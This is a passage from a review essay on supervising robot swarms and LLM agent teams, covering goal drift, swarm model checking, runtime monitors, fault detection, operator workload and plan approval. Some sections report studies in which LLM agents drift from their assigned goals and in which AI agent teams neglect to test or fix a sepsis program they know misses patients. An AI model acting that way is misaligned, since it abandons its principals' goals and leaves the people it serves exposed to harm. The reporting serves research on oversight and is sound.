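A planner that works for hours may also gradually stop pursuing its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. The measurements so far come from software agents, not robots. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs a simulated stock portfolio and a goal that conflicts with another one. An agent drifts through action if it buys stocks that serve the competing goal, or saves its money when it should invest. In some tests the agent has to switch away from a temporary goal, and it drifts through inaction if it fails to sell the stocks it bought for that goal. A robot that keeps searching room 7 after the evacuation makes a similar mistake. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that drift through inaction is more frequent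 than drift through action.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) adds a simulated emergency room and counts inversions, the pairs of patients that an agent has put in the wrong order. If the correct order is A, B, C and the agent's queue is B, C, A, there are two inversions. A similar count could show whether a rescue team still follows the officer's priorities, if someone has written down the correct order.

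Different causes of drift need different repairs. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates commitment drift, where the goal is missing from the agent's later context, from binding drift, where the goal is still there but is no longer connected to the right object. A search planner with commitment drift might keep mapping rooms after "find casualties" has dropped out of its prompt. One with binding drift might still have that goal and a report of a casualty in room 7, but send the rescue robot to room 9. Repeating the goal would help the first planner but probably not the second.

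Running out of memory does not fully explain drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered, with no clear link to how full its context was. The survey also warns that compressing an agent's context can silently erase content and cause drift. Mendoza and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the mission and its rules in every prompt and summarising only the state. But if the officer mentioned halfway through that a child was missing, and nobody added this to the map or the rules, the next summary would leave it out.

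*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. A good plan does not prevent it, and a check at the end may come after much wasted effort. The paper proposes a separate agent that learns to detect and correct drift during the work.

### When every agent leaves the problem to another

A team can also fail its purpose when every member keeps to its own subgoal. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents were better than single agents at achieving business goals, but less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. The agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models, wrote software and consulting proposals, so the results are not evidence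 about robots.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one module. In the main task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The share of sepsis cases caught was lower for the team than for the single agent by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from one agent therefore doesn't predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

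Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and so discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but the difference fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. Another LLM identified these behaviours from the transcripts. It had to quote evidence for each one, but it had each run's outcome beforehand, which could have influenced its judgement. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap on the news task much less clearly.

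In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document setting out the requirements for the whole system and appointed a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for meeting them and could change any file. Together, these raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team. A safety lead alone raised it by 26 points, though unevenly across models. The document alone raised it by 15 points, but inconsistently. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program and seems to have worked by making them more cautious.

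Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. This is a problem for joint intentions, which give every member a duty to the team. STEAM enforces that duty with rules that fire whenever a listed condition holds, but an LLM with the same duty in its prompt may still leave the problem to others.

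For the building search, these results suggest assigning one robot to keep the exit clear instead of giving every robot that instruction. The safety lead in the experiment could test the whole program and edit any part of it. Under Letier and van Lamsweerde's conditions, a robot can take this job only if it can similarly observe the whole doorway and make the other robots move.

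## Verifying what the whole group does

Posting a robot at the exit helps during a mission, but a fire officer would also want to know beforehand whether the robots tend to block the exit. Testing each robot on its own can't show this because, as Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) note, a swarm's overall behaviour is often difficult to predict from the program each robot runs. Engineers can simulate the whole group instead, but a simulation covers only the situations they choose to run.

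### Modelling every robot

Model checking aims to cover every situation. An engineer describes the robots as a set of discrete states, and a program searches everything the group could do for a violation of a stated property. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led to it.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, applied model checking to Alpha, an algorithm meant to keep a moving swarm in radio contact. A robot normally drives straight ahead. If it loses contact with another robot and has too few contacts left, it turns round, and when it regains a contact, it turns in a random direction. They checked whether all the robots are guaranteed to be connected eventually, and found that they are not. In one counterexample, three robots on a five-by-five grid follow their rules at every step but end up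 driving south for ever, and one of them never gets back into range.

The number of combinations to search soon grows too large for a computer, a problem engineers call state explosion. On an eight-by-eight grid, each robot in the standard model can be in any of 64 cells, face four directions and have two motion settings, which makes 512 states. Three robots that take turns have 512³ × 3, or about 400 million, combinations. A fourth robot would raise this to about 275 billion. The robots can't reach most of these combinations, but earlier researchers still had to stop at three robots and 64 cells.

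Antuña and colleagues shrank the model by describing every position relative to one reference robot, so that arrangements differing only by a shift or rotation count as one. For three robots on a six-by-six grid, this cut checking time from almost ten hours to seven minutes. The saving depends on every part of the grid being alike. In a building with a fixed exit, the model would have to track where the exit lies relative to the reference robot, which would bring back the states the method removed.

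The result also depends on how the engineer models the robots. When Antuña and colleagues remodelled Alpha with explicit collision avoidance, they got different results for the same configurations. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* adds that most methods for checking larger swarms leave out the robots' physical motion, which can cause unforeseen behaviour.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

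If all the robots run the same program, an engineer can often use a counting abstraction, which records how many robots are in each state but not which ones. Twenty robots with six possible states each have 6²⁰ combinations, nearly four quadrillion, but only 53,130 possible sets of counts.

Many swarm robots also change state partly by chance. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, by Konur, Dixon and Fisher, applies automated verification to such swarms. A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely a property is to hold, which is often more useful than a yes or no.

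Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that counting requires identical robots, so a team with gas robots and camera robots would need separate counts for each type. Counting also discards positions. A count of four searching robots is the same whether they are in four different rooms or all in the exit corridor, unless the engineer makes "in the corridor" a separate state.

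### Any number of robots

Proving that a property holds for a swarm of 20 robots doesn't prove that it holds for 21, so parameterised verification tries to determine whether it holds for every swarm size at once. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses a constraint solver to check, for instance, that two agents will never be in a restricted area together, however many agents there are. Kouvaros and Lomuscio check a formula on one small abstract model that represents a swarm of any size. They tried this method on Alpha. Other researchers look for a cut-off, which is a swarm size whose behaviour represents that of all the others.

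Any such program has limits. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, fixed the number of robots but left the size of the ring open. The robots stand on separate places around the ring and have no memory, no messages and no shared sense of direction. Each robot looks at the distances between robots, decides from these alone whether to move one place, and then acts on that decision. With five robots on a ring of ten places, a robot's view might be (3, 4, 1, 2, 0). The next robot is three places away, the one after that is four places further on, and the final zero means that another robot shares its place.

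A problem is decidable if some program can always give the right answer. Here, the program must determine whether any such algorithm has a given property on rings of every size. Whether such a program exists depends on the property and on the robots' timing.

| Timing | "The robots never reach a bad arrangement" | "The robots reach the desired arrangement" |
|---|---|---|
| All robots look and move together | Decidable | Undecidable |
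| Some of the robots look and move together at each step | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Each robot looks and moves at its own pace | Undecidable in general | Undecidable |

In the last row, a robot may look, wait, and then move based on a view that is no longer correct, like the robots with old position reports in task allocation. Safety becomes decidable again for a class of algorithms in which the robots in effect move one at a time.

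A prohibition such as "never block the exit" (middle column) is easier to check than an achievement such as "eventually search every room" (right-hand column). The undecidability results do not rule out a proof for one particular algorithm. But handwritten proofs in this field have often contained errors, and model checkers have found bugs in published algorithms. Sangnier and colleagues suggest using their method as a sanity check and to prove intermediate steps of a handwritten proof.

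### The cloakroom study

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, combined model checking with simulations and real robots at the University of Bristol. Their swarm runs a public cloakroom. In the version they tested, five round robots, each 25 cm across, search an arena of 3.7 by 3.7 metres for three carriers, which are platforms for transporting jackets. A robot drives under a carrier, lifts it and takes it to a deposit area along one wall. The study set these requirements:

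- No robot may ever enter the red zone, an area of 85 by 185 cm in front of the fire exit.
- No more than one robot at a time may enter the amber zone, a strip 50 cm wide around the red zone.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site at any time. A robot counts as stationary after ten seconds without moving.

With five robots, a single stationary one is already 20% of the swarm, so the last rule allows none.

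The state machine has six states. A robot is searching, picking up or dropping off, and each of these has a matching state for avoiding obstacles. At each time step, a searching robot switches to avoidance with probability *Pₐ*. If it does not, it finds a carrier with probability *Pₛ*. It therefore goes on to pick up a carrier with probability

(1 − *Pₐ*) × *Pₛ*

and keeps searching with probability (1 − *Pₐ*)(1 − *Pₛ*). The model of the swarm has the same six states, with a count of the robots in each.

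No state refers to the fire exit. The robots search by random walk, and in the physical trials the coloured tape around the zones was only for human observers. The rule about the exit was in the requirements, but no robot had any version of it. The red zone covers more than a tenth of the floor, so at least one robot probably wandered in.

Abeywickrama and colleagues gathered their evidence in four steps:

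1. They ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each in a simple simulator, in which robots detect objects perfectly and carriers vanish once delivered.
2. They ran ten more trials of the same length in a detailed simulator with gravity, friction, collisions and sensor noise. It uses the same code as the physical robots.
3. They averaged the data from each simulator over its trials, sorted the robots' state probabilities into five levels, and built Markov chains, models that move from state to state with given probabilities. The model checker PRISM then tested about 55 properties, such as the probability that a robot enters the red zone within a given time.
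4. They ran five trials with physical robots, while an array of cameras recorded each robot's position.

The robots broke the exit rule at every level. In the chain built from the simple simulator, a robot was in the red zone in 14 of 200 time steps, and PRISM's counterexample reached the zone at step 11. In the chain built from the detailed simulator, a robot was in the zone in 46 time steps. The physical robots did worse than the simulated ones on every measure.

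| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

In the physical trials, a robot was in the forbidden zone for more than a third of the time. The largest relative gap is in the middle row, the only one that requires several robots to be in the same place. This suggests the simulator was least accurate about crowding, although there were only five trials. The cameras also lost sight of robots underneath carriers. Position data covered 79% to 90% of each trial, and the longest gap in any one robot's data was 22.8 seconds.

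Abeywickrama and colleagues think the agreement between the levels justifies the cost of changing the design. The physical trials deserve most of the weight, because the formal model is not independent evidence. It was built from simulation data, and its 46 steps in the red zone match the 46 seconds that the detailed simulator had already recorded. PRISM searches the model exhaustively, but any errors in the simulator carry over into it. Averaging can also hide rare events, since the average would hardly change if a robot blocked the exit in one trial out of 1,000.

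PRISM was more useful for questions that are hard to answer by watching the robots. In the simple simulation, the robots were in avoidance states more often than in working states. They could dodge each other indefinitely without delivering anything, and the designers plan to add random time limits to avoidance.

The study found the blocked exit because somebody had already drawn a red zone in front of it. If the danger had been robots gathering at the foot of a wheelchair ramp, checking properties about the exit would not have revealed it. For the exit, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a Bluetooth beacon and a program that makes robots avoid it, which would finally give each robot a version of the rule. They have not tested this yet.

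### From hazards to a safety case

The cloakroom requirements come from a process described by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*. Existing safety standards for robots deal with individual machines, not with hazards that emerge from a swarm. AERoS adapts a method for assuring machine learning and has six stages:

1. **Scope.** Engineers identify hazards for the whole swarm, such as blocked paths, and describe the robots and their surroundings.
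2. **Safety requirements.** They turn the hazards into measurable limits, which an expert reviews and simulations test.
3. **Data.** They decide which conditions the tests must include and how much information each robot can have.
4. **Behaviour.** They design the robots' rules by any method they like and test the result.
5. **Verification.** They choose a method for each requirement. Simulation or physical tests suit a faulty wheel, whose movements are hard to model formally, while probabilistic model checking suits the time robots spend standing still.
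6. **Deployment.** They test the real robots in realistic conditions, with a way to shut down the whole swarm, and record where they expect reality to differ from the tests.

At every stage, the engineers add to a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. If a later stage reveals a problem, they return to an earlier stage.

The requirements cover faults as well as normal operation. For example, if a tenth of the robots lose all communication, the increase in the number of stationary robots must stay below 10%. Limits like these suit a swarm better than requiring every robot to work perfectly, because with many robots some will usually be faulty. AERoS's designers have not yet published a worked example of all six stages.

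The data stage is difficult in practice because the example constraints let a robot exchange data with other robots, or with an operator's terminal, only within five metres. That range covers nearly all of a laboratory arena four metres wide. At an event with 10,000 visitors, most of the swarm could be out of range, so a robot could not work out what share of the others had stopped.

### Checking the group while it works

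Runtime verification checks the robots' actual behavior against a stated property, so it can catch violations that did not appear in simulation. Where the check can run depends on the data it needs.

| Condition | Data needed | Where the check can run |
|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly near people | The robot's own speed and sensors | On each robot |
| Do not collide within the next few seconds | Predicted positions of two robots | On either robot, if the other's message arrives |
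| Check room 12 for gas before anybody enters | Events from two robots, in the right order | On a camera robot that receives the gas result, or on a central monitor |
| Keep the exit clear | A view of the exit, or every robot's position | On a camera or robot at the exit, or on a central monitor |
| Keep the share of stationary robots below 10% | Every robot's movements and the current size of the swarm | On a monitor that receives reports from all the robots |

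Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested a collision check on eight drones outdoors. Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, given its speed and GPS error, and broadcasts the box. If a box it receives overlaps its own, the drone brakes and hovers. In the test, a ground station ordered all the drones to fly to the same point.

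The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, an average of 3.2 seconds in advance. But 140 is also the reported number of individual drone flights, and the full group of eight flew only six times, so the collisions were probably not 140 separate swarm tests. Even so, the evidence is unusually realistic. Phillips and colleagues found that, of 330 recent papers on swarm control, verification and task management, 8% included outdoor experiments and 1% used more than three drones outdoors.

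Only about 60% of the messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five messages will get through with a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. This assumes that losses are independent, which is false if they come in bursts, and that all five messages have time to arrive. With the longest delay they measured, 2.8 seconds, only three could arrive within the four-second horizon, and the probability falls to 94%.

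Collisions are relatively easy to check for because the two robots involved have all the necessary data between them. Avoiding a collision can still cause trouble for the group. For example, if eight ground robots brake in front of an exit to avoid hitting each other, they block the exit.

### When the right answer is "unknown"

A monitor for the whole group needs reports from many robots, and some will go missing. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) shows why a monitor with missing reports cannot always give a correct yes-or-no answer. Suppose a monitor must raise an alarm if three robots are in the exit corridor together. Two report that they are there, and nothing arrives from the third. The third may be elsewhere with nothing to report, or it may be in the corridor with its message blocked. The monitor has the same data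 in both cases, so if it must answer yes or no by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them.

Kekatos and colleagues prove this for any condition that a set of events from at least two robots can establish, if an adversary can block messages. A monitor that must never be wrong and must answer on time therefore needs a third answer, "unknown". The most dangerous mistake is a false all-clear, because the operator cannot tell it from a correct one.

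Their protocol reduces the number of unknowns by making gaps in the evidence visible:

- Each robot numbers its own events. If events 4 and 6 arrive, event 5 must be missing.
- Each robot regularly sends its latest number. This reveals a lost final event, which leaves no gap, and the absence of these messages reveals that a robot has gone silent.
- Robots report joining and leaving as numbered events. Otherwise, a robot that has left the mission looks the same as one whose radio is jammed.
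- The monitor issues an all-clear only up to the latest time for which it has every robot's complete record. The answer is therefore slightly out of date, and during prolonged jamming it can become very old.

The tests used four simulated vehicles on a surveillance mission planned by a language model. One rule, much like the gas rule, forbade entering a sensitive zone before authorisation. The group broke a rule in nine incidents. Checks on the individual vehicles gave a false all-clear in all nine, because each vehicle complied with its own limits. A central monitor without the protocol gave a false all-clear in three, and the protocol gave none.

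The regular number reports add little data. Each vehicle sent 364 bytes per reporting period when it sent these and all event reports, and leaving out the number reports saved only 24 bytes. Without them, 25 of 72 checks gave a false all-clear, compared with none of 69 when they were included, though 26 of those 69 checks returned "unknown".

Reports about which vehicles were still in the group mattered just as much. In a separate test, vehicles had to cover four sectors, and one vehicle either left or lost its radio link. A monitor that treated silence as departure gave 24 false all-clears. A monitor that treated the silent vehicle as still present gave none, but it left 27 checks unresolved even though the vehicle's departure had already settled them. When vehicles reported their departures, the monitor correctly decided all 24 checks of missions in which a vehicle left.

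A robot that collects its neighbours' reports can also be destroyed. If that robot numbers the events, the numbering disappears with it, and in the tests the loss went undetected for the rest of the mission. Kekatos and colleagues therefore have each robot number its own events and keep them until the monitor itself confirms receipt. The surviving robots can then resend the lost reports.

A swarm without a central controller can have a central monitor of this kind, but only if a network carries every robot's reports to it. The protocol also assumes that robots report correctly. A gas robot with a broken sensor can wrongly report room 12 as clear without leaving a gap in the numbering. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments test whether the evidence arrives, not whether the rule is right. They got the correct answers for comparison by running essentially the same rule on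 the complete data.

### Finding faulty robots

A monitor can detect that too many robots have stopped without identifying the cause, which may be a single robot. Luckcuck and colleagues describe one robot with stuck wheels holding a swarm in place. *Bugs with Features* (2025) treats this as one of the most severe failures, in which a robot stops for good and its neighbours keep reacting to it without recognising that it is faulty.

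In active fault detection, robots monitor themselves or each other and send a signal when they find a fault. In passive detection, a robot only watches its neighbours and compares their motion with how a healthy robot should move. It can then leave a neighbour that moves too slowly out of its calculations. Passive detection works even when the faulty robot's radio has also failed. But a slow robot isn't necessarily faulty. A robot holding a fire door open should be standing still, and every robot in a crowd at the exit moves slowly.

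Faults that come and go are harder to catch. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025), robots compare information that reaches them along different paths through the network. If the versions disagree by more than chance would explain, the robots reroute their messages until the fault clears. In formation tests, the method detected faults with high accuracy and few false alarms, and the robots still reached their formations. The method needs a network that stays connected, which a group split between two floors may not have.

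*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) argues for acting before a robot fails, because a dead robot in a corridor is an obstacle that may be impossible to remove. The proposed system detects wear early enough for the robot to drive itself to a safe place for repair. The best time for the warning depends on how far the robot has to travel. Warning too early takes a useful robot out of the search, but warning too late may leave it stranded in the exit corridor.

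## What an operator can see, approve and correct

A monitor can warn the fire officer that robots are crowding the exit, but the officer still has to work out why. The robots may be gathering in the wrong place, or they may just be passing through. To choose a good command, the officer also has to predict how the group will respond to it.

### Reading a group's behaviour

Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, cite earlier studies in which people struggled to recognise swarm states and predict the effects of their own commands. Their own experiment suggests that prediction is hard even with a very small swarm. They asked 21 people to move ten simulated robots past obstacles to a goal. Participants had to write a list of behaviours in advance, such as "flock north" or "move towards each other", with a duration for each, and could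 not steer the robots. The program then drew the robots' paths, and participants could revise the list until four minutes were up.

On the maps they completed, participants who wrote their own lists took about 158 seconds to find one that brought every robot to the goal. Each list took them about 20 seconds, so they made roughly eight attempts. They had a complete map, and the robots followed their rules exactly. A fire officer has neither advantage and can't rerun the search. It is unclear how often participants succeeded, because Li and colleagues give a completion rate of about a quarter in one sentence and about three quarters in another. The figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the failure rate.

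Eleven of the participants could instead enter only the durations and let a program find the best behaviours to fill them. They used this aid for a quarter of their lists, and as a group they did no better than the others. Li and colleagues suggest one reason. If the durations were too short to reach the goal, the program chose the path that ended closest to it, even if an obstacle lay between that endpoint and the goal. This path was optimal by the program's measure but looked like a mistake to the user.

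Commands that refer to the whole group can make control easier. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), people in virtual reality used a sheepdog-like robot to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen. They either steered the robot with a joystick or gave it commands such as "flank left" and "drive". For each command, a program calculated the robot's position from the outline of the flock. The commands improved performance and reduced the workload participants reported.

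An outline works for herding because the aim is to move the whole group. It would be less useful in a building search, where the outline around ten robots looks the same whether the robot in room 7 is searching or stuck. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that heat maps and other summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still need to look at individual robots to diagnose faults.

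### When a correction comes too early

When robots are scattered across a hall, it is sometimes better for an officer to wait before sending another command, because the swarm may need time to settle. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term neglect benevolence for this effect in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. Sycara (2016) contrasts it with neglect tolerance, an older idea that assumes a robot's performance falls while its operator ignores it.

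Suppose the officer wants the swarm to finish as early as possible. Let *T*(*x*) be the time it needs after the new command if it starts from state *x*, and let *x*(*t*) be its state after *t* seconds of waiting. Waiting helps if

*t* + *T*(*x*(*t*)) < *T*(*x*(0)).

In this example with invented numbers, a group of robots is spread over 16 metres and is drawing together, halving its width every ten seconds. The officer wants it to go through a doorway two metres wide. Going through takes ten seconds if the group is no wider than the doorway when the command arrives. Each extra metre of width at that moment adds six seconds, because the outer robots get in each other's way.

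| Command arrives (s) | Width of group (m) | Time to get through (s) | Finished at (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 94 | 94 |
| 10 | 8 | 46 | 56 |
| 20 | 4 | 22 | 42 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 40 | 1 | 10 | 50 |

An officer who acts immediately finishes 54 seconds later than one who waits half a minute. After that, waiting only wastes time.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of systems with linear equations of motion, and gave an algorithm to calculate the best moment to act. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to approximate that moment. A display helps if it shows the quantities on which the robots are converging, which in the example would be the width of the group. But according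 to Li and colleagues, people almost always act too early.

Communication delays make commands harder to time. If a command takes ten seconds to arrive, the officer in the example should send it while the group is still four metres wide. In Walker and colleagues' experiment, delays affected how well people could find targets with a swarm, and a display that predicted the swarm's future state helped remove the effect.

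Waiting is good advice only if the swarm is heading for the right result. Robots gathering on a patch of soot instead of the mat by the exit also draw steadily together, and waiting lets more of them collect in the wrong place. A display of the group's width would look the same in both cases. The officer needs to know where the robots are settling as well as how closely they have gathered, but an emergency stop should not be delayed to find out either.

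### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The best field evidence on workload comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which held its final exercise in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

The commander sat in a building with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team had prepared a mission plan in phases, and the commander decided when to start each one. The commander could also order "tactics", ready-made behaviours such as surveying the outside of a building. A central program called the dispatcher chose suitable vehicles unless the commander named them. The vehicles then planned their own routes.

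Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. A program used these data to estimate workload every five seconds and counted any value of 60 or more as overload. Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that the commanders frequently crossed this threshold. Overload occurred in eight of twelve shifts, but in only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%.

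The shift on 16 November was much harder than the average suggests. With visitors watching, the commander launched a plan for 91 real vehicles at once. During the visitors' 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% afterwards. The highest estimate came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to determine which vehicles were still blocked above the launch area, and whether returning vehicles had finished their work or the simulated enemy had put them out of action. The longest unbroken overload, three minutes and 35 seconds, came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Giving orders also raised the workload, but at both extremes the commander was trying to find out the state of the fleet.

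After a launch, the commander usually waits for the vehicles to clear blockages by themselves. This time the commander stepped in early to get the vehicles out over the town while the visitors watched, and was overloaded within the first five minutes. This may be an example of neglect benevolence outside the laboratory, but Adams and colleagues don't call it that, and they don't compare the result with what would have happened if the commander had waited.

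The workload figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. One commander, however, rated vision as the largest part of the work. The noise meter kept failing, and the team replaced the bad readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress and fatigue probably also raised the estimates. At 10:43, during the longest overload, the program rated the commander's physical workload above 60, although the commander was hardly moving.

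The "100 robots" in the title also needs explaining. On 16 November the commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and reached 103 different vehicles only after the team had added 30 simulated ones. Two commanders worked together in the shift with the most vehicles, which included 140 real ones. Both had helped develop the system since 2017. Other people changed the batteries and watched for safety problems. The exercise is still impressive, but a fire officer with a day's training would probably manage fewer vehicles.

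The number of vehicles also changes during a mission, as batteries run down and replacements arrive. Hunt and colleagues tested how this affects people by showing 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to report which of four colours it was and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

Small changes in the number of drones between clips hardly affected accuracy. Compared with no change, accuracy was lower when the number rose by eight or more and higher when it fell by that much. Compared with clips where the number had stayed the same, participants rated a clip as equally or less demanding after a small increase, and as equally or more demanding after a small decrease. These differences in rated workload disappeared after large changes.

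Hunt and colleagues conclude that small increases let people adjust gradually, that some workload persists after small decreases, and that large changes clear the effect of the earlier workload. They count the last result as support for their third hypothesis, which was that larger jumps would cause larger deviations from the no-change ratings. But the workload ratings showed the opposite. A simpler explanation may be that people who rate their workload after every clip stay close to their previous rating unless the number of drones has obviously changed.

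Hunt and colleagues advise adding robots gradually and using larger steps to clear leftover workload. This is easy to do, but their evidence comes from people watching clips, and they expect real operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

Some researchers want machines to take over more of the work whenever sensors detect that the operator is overloaded. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory system that did this and improved performance in simulated aircraft supervision. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) warns that operators may not understand why the level of autonomy has changed, and that employers could later use the data to rank or discipline them. The reading at 10:43 also suggests that a stressed commander who is still coping could lose authority while trying to find out what is happening.

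### What a finished mission shows

Adams and colleagues answer yes partly on the grounds that the commanders completed their missions. That is good evidence that the radios, interface and vehicles worked together, often in bad conditions. Whether the results matched what somebody wanted depends on what counted as completion.

On 16 November, the team aimed to place every working vehicle in the launch zone, launch them all immediately and keep activity high for half an hour. The commander said afterwards that the major goal had been achieved. The simulated enemy had disabled many of the vehicles, but the amount of activity still met these objectives. It would not have satisfied someone who wanted the vehicles to find a particular person.

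The exercise also made identification easy. Printed tags stood for civilians, enemies and bombs, and the vehicles looked up each tag's number in a table. A completed mission therefore shows that a vehicle could find and read a tag, but not that it could tell an injured person from a rescuer kneeling beside them.

To find out whether a mission matched the operator's intent, somebody has to check conditions that the mission's score leaves out. In the Bristol cloakroom study, cameras recorded how long robots stood in front of the fire exit, which nobody could have learned from a count of delivered jackets. The officer could check the unstated part of the intent by reviewing a recording afterwards and marking anything that should not have happened. This review comes too late to change that mission but can improve the next specification.

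### Approving a plan before it starts

An operator can prevent some failures by checking the plan before the robots move. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the operator explains the task in speech or marks it on an image, and a language model writes a plan for the drones. The interface shows a short summary, the model's reasoning on request, and the code the drones would run. Nothing runs until the operator confirms the plan. If the operator rejects it and gives a reason, the model has to write a new plan that accounts for that reason.

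Ten drone operators tested four methods on ten simulated disaster scenes, for a total of 100 runs per method. One drone mapped obstacles, another looked for body heat, and a third relayed messages. A collision, a lost link or entry into a zone of strong wind counted as a failure.

| Method | Missions completed | Survivors found | Mission time (s) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 | 71.2 |
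| LLM without added knowledge or examples | 11% | 68.5% | 393 | 68.5 |
| Full planner, no review | 62% | 79.8% | 387 | 42.8 |
| Full planner with review | 94% | 94.8% | 463 | 28.3 |

Review evidently helped a great deal, but the help may not have come from approving plans. Without review, 38 missions failed, and 19 of those failures involved wind zones. These zones appear at random places more than a minute into the mission, so an operator who approves a plan before take-off can't know where they will be. With review, only six missions failed for any reason, so at least some of the improvement must have come from warnings or corrections during the flight. Ji and colleagues give the example of an operator who tells the drones to avoid the north-west after a weather alert.

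The effect of review on workload is also unclear. In the results table, operators reported less workload with review than without it, but Ji and colleagues write in the text that review raised workload from 28.3 to 42.8, so one of the two is the wrong way round. Their headline 42.9% reduction in workload compared with manual coding is a fall of 42.9 points, or about 60%.

An operator's confirmation ensures only that the drones run the approved code. If the operator overlooks a mistake in that code, the drones will carry it out. Ji and colleagues therefore overstate the effect of confirmation when they write that it completely removes the risk of errors by the language model during execution.

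The experiment did not measure how often people approve faulty plans, which is the crucial question about approval. A direct test would put known faults into some of the plans, vary the plans' length and the time allowed for review, and count how many of the faulty ones people approve. The mission times give only a hint. Missions with review took 76 seconds longer on average, and some of this was probably flying time, because failed missions ended early. Seventy-six seconds is enough to read a summary for three drones, but hardly enough to check the code line by line.

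The summary may not show the problem either. In the two-line plan for room 12, the cell that should have made the camera robot wait for the gas check was empty. A summary such as "check the room for gas and search it for casualties" would still have sounded right. An operator would be more likely to catch the fault if the interface listed each of the officer's conditions beside the step that satisfies it, because the gas rule would have no step beside it.

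Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the interface shows. Longo cites a test in which drones estimated people's heart rates with an average error of about 14 beats per minute and got no result from a third of the recordings. A list that ranks casualties by urgency could place a person with no reading at the bottom or leave them out, and an officer who approved it would not know that mud or poor light had prevented the reading. Longo recommends that interfaces display this uncertainty instead of merging it into a single score or colour.

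### Supervising by exception

If robots have to wait for approval of every change, they lose time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HECTOR*, let the robots carry on while the operator watches and intervenes when something looks wrong. Their operator can make four kinds of request during a mission:

- add a new mission, by voice, text or template
- cancel a mission
- change a mission's deadline or priority
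- move particular robots to a mission

The planner writes each mission as a temporal logic formula, divides it into tasks and forms a team for each group of tasks. It replans after every request, when the robots have completed more than half of the planned tasks, or when a team reports that it can't continue. The interface shows the formulas, the order of the tasks, a timetable and a map of the robots.

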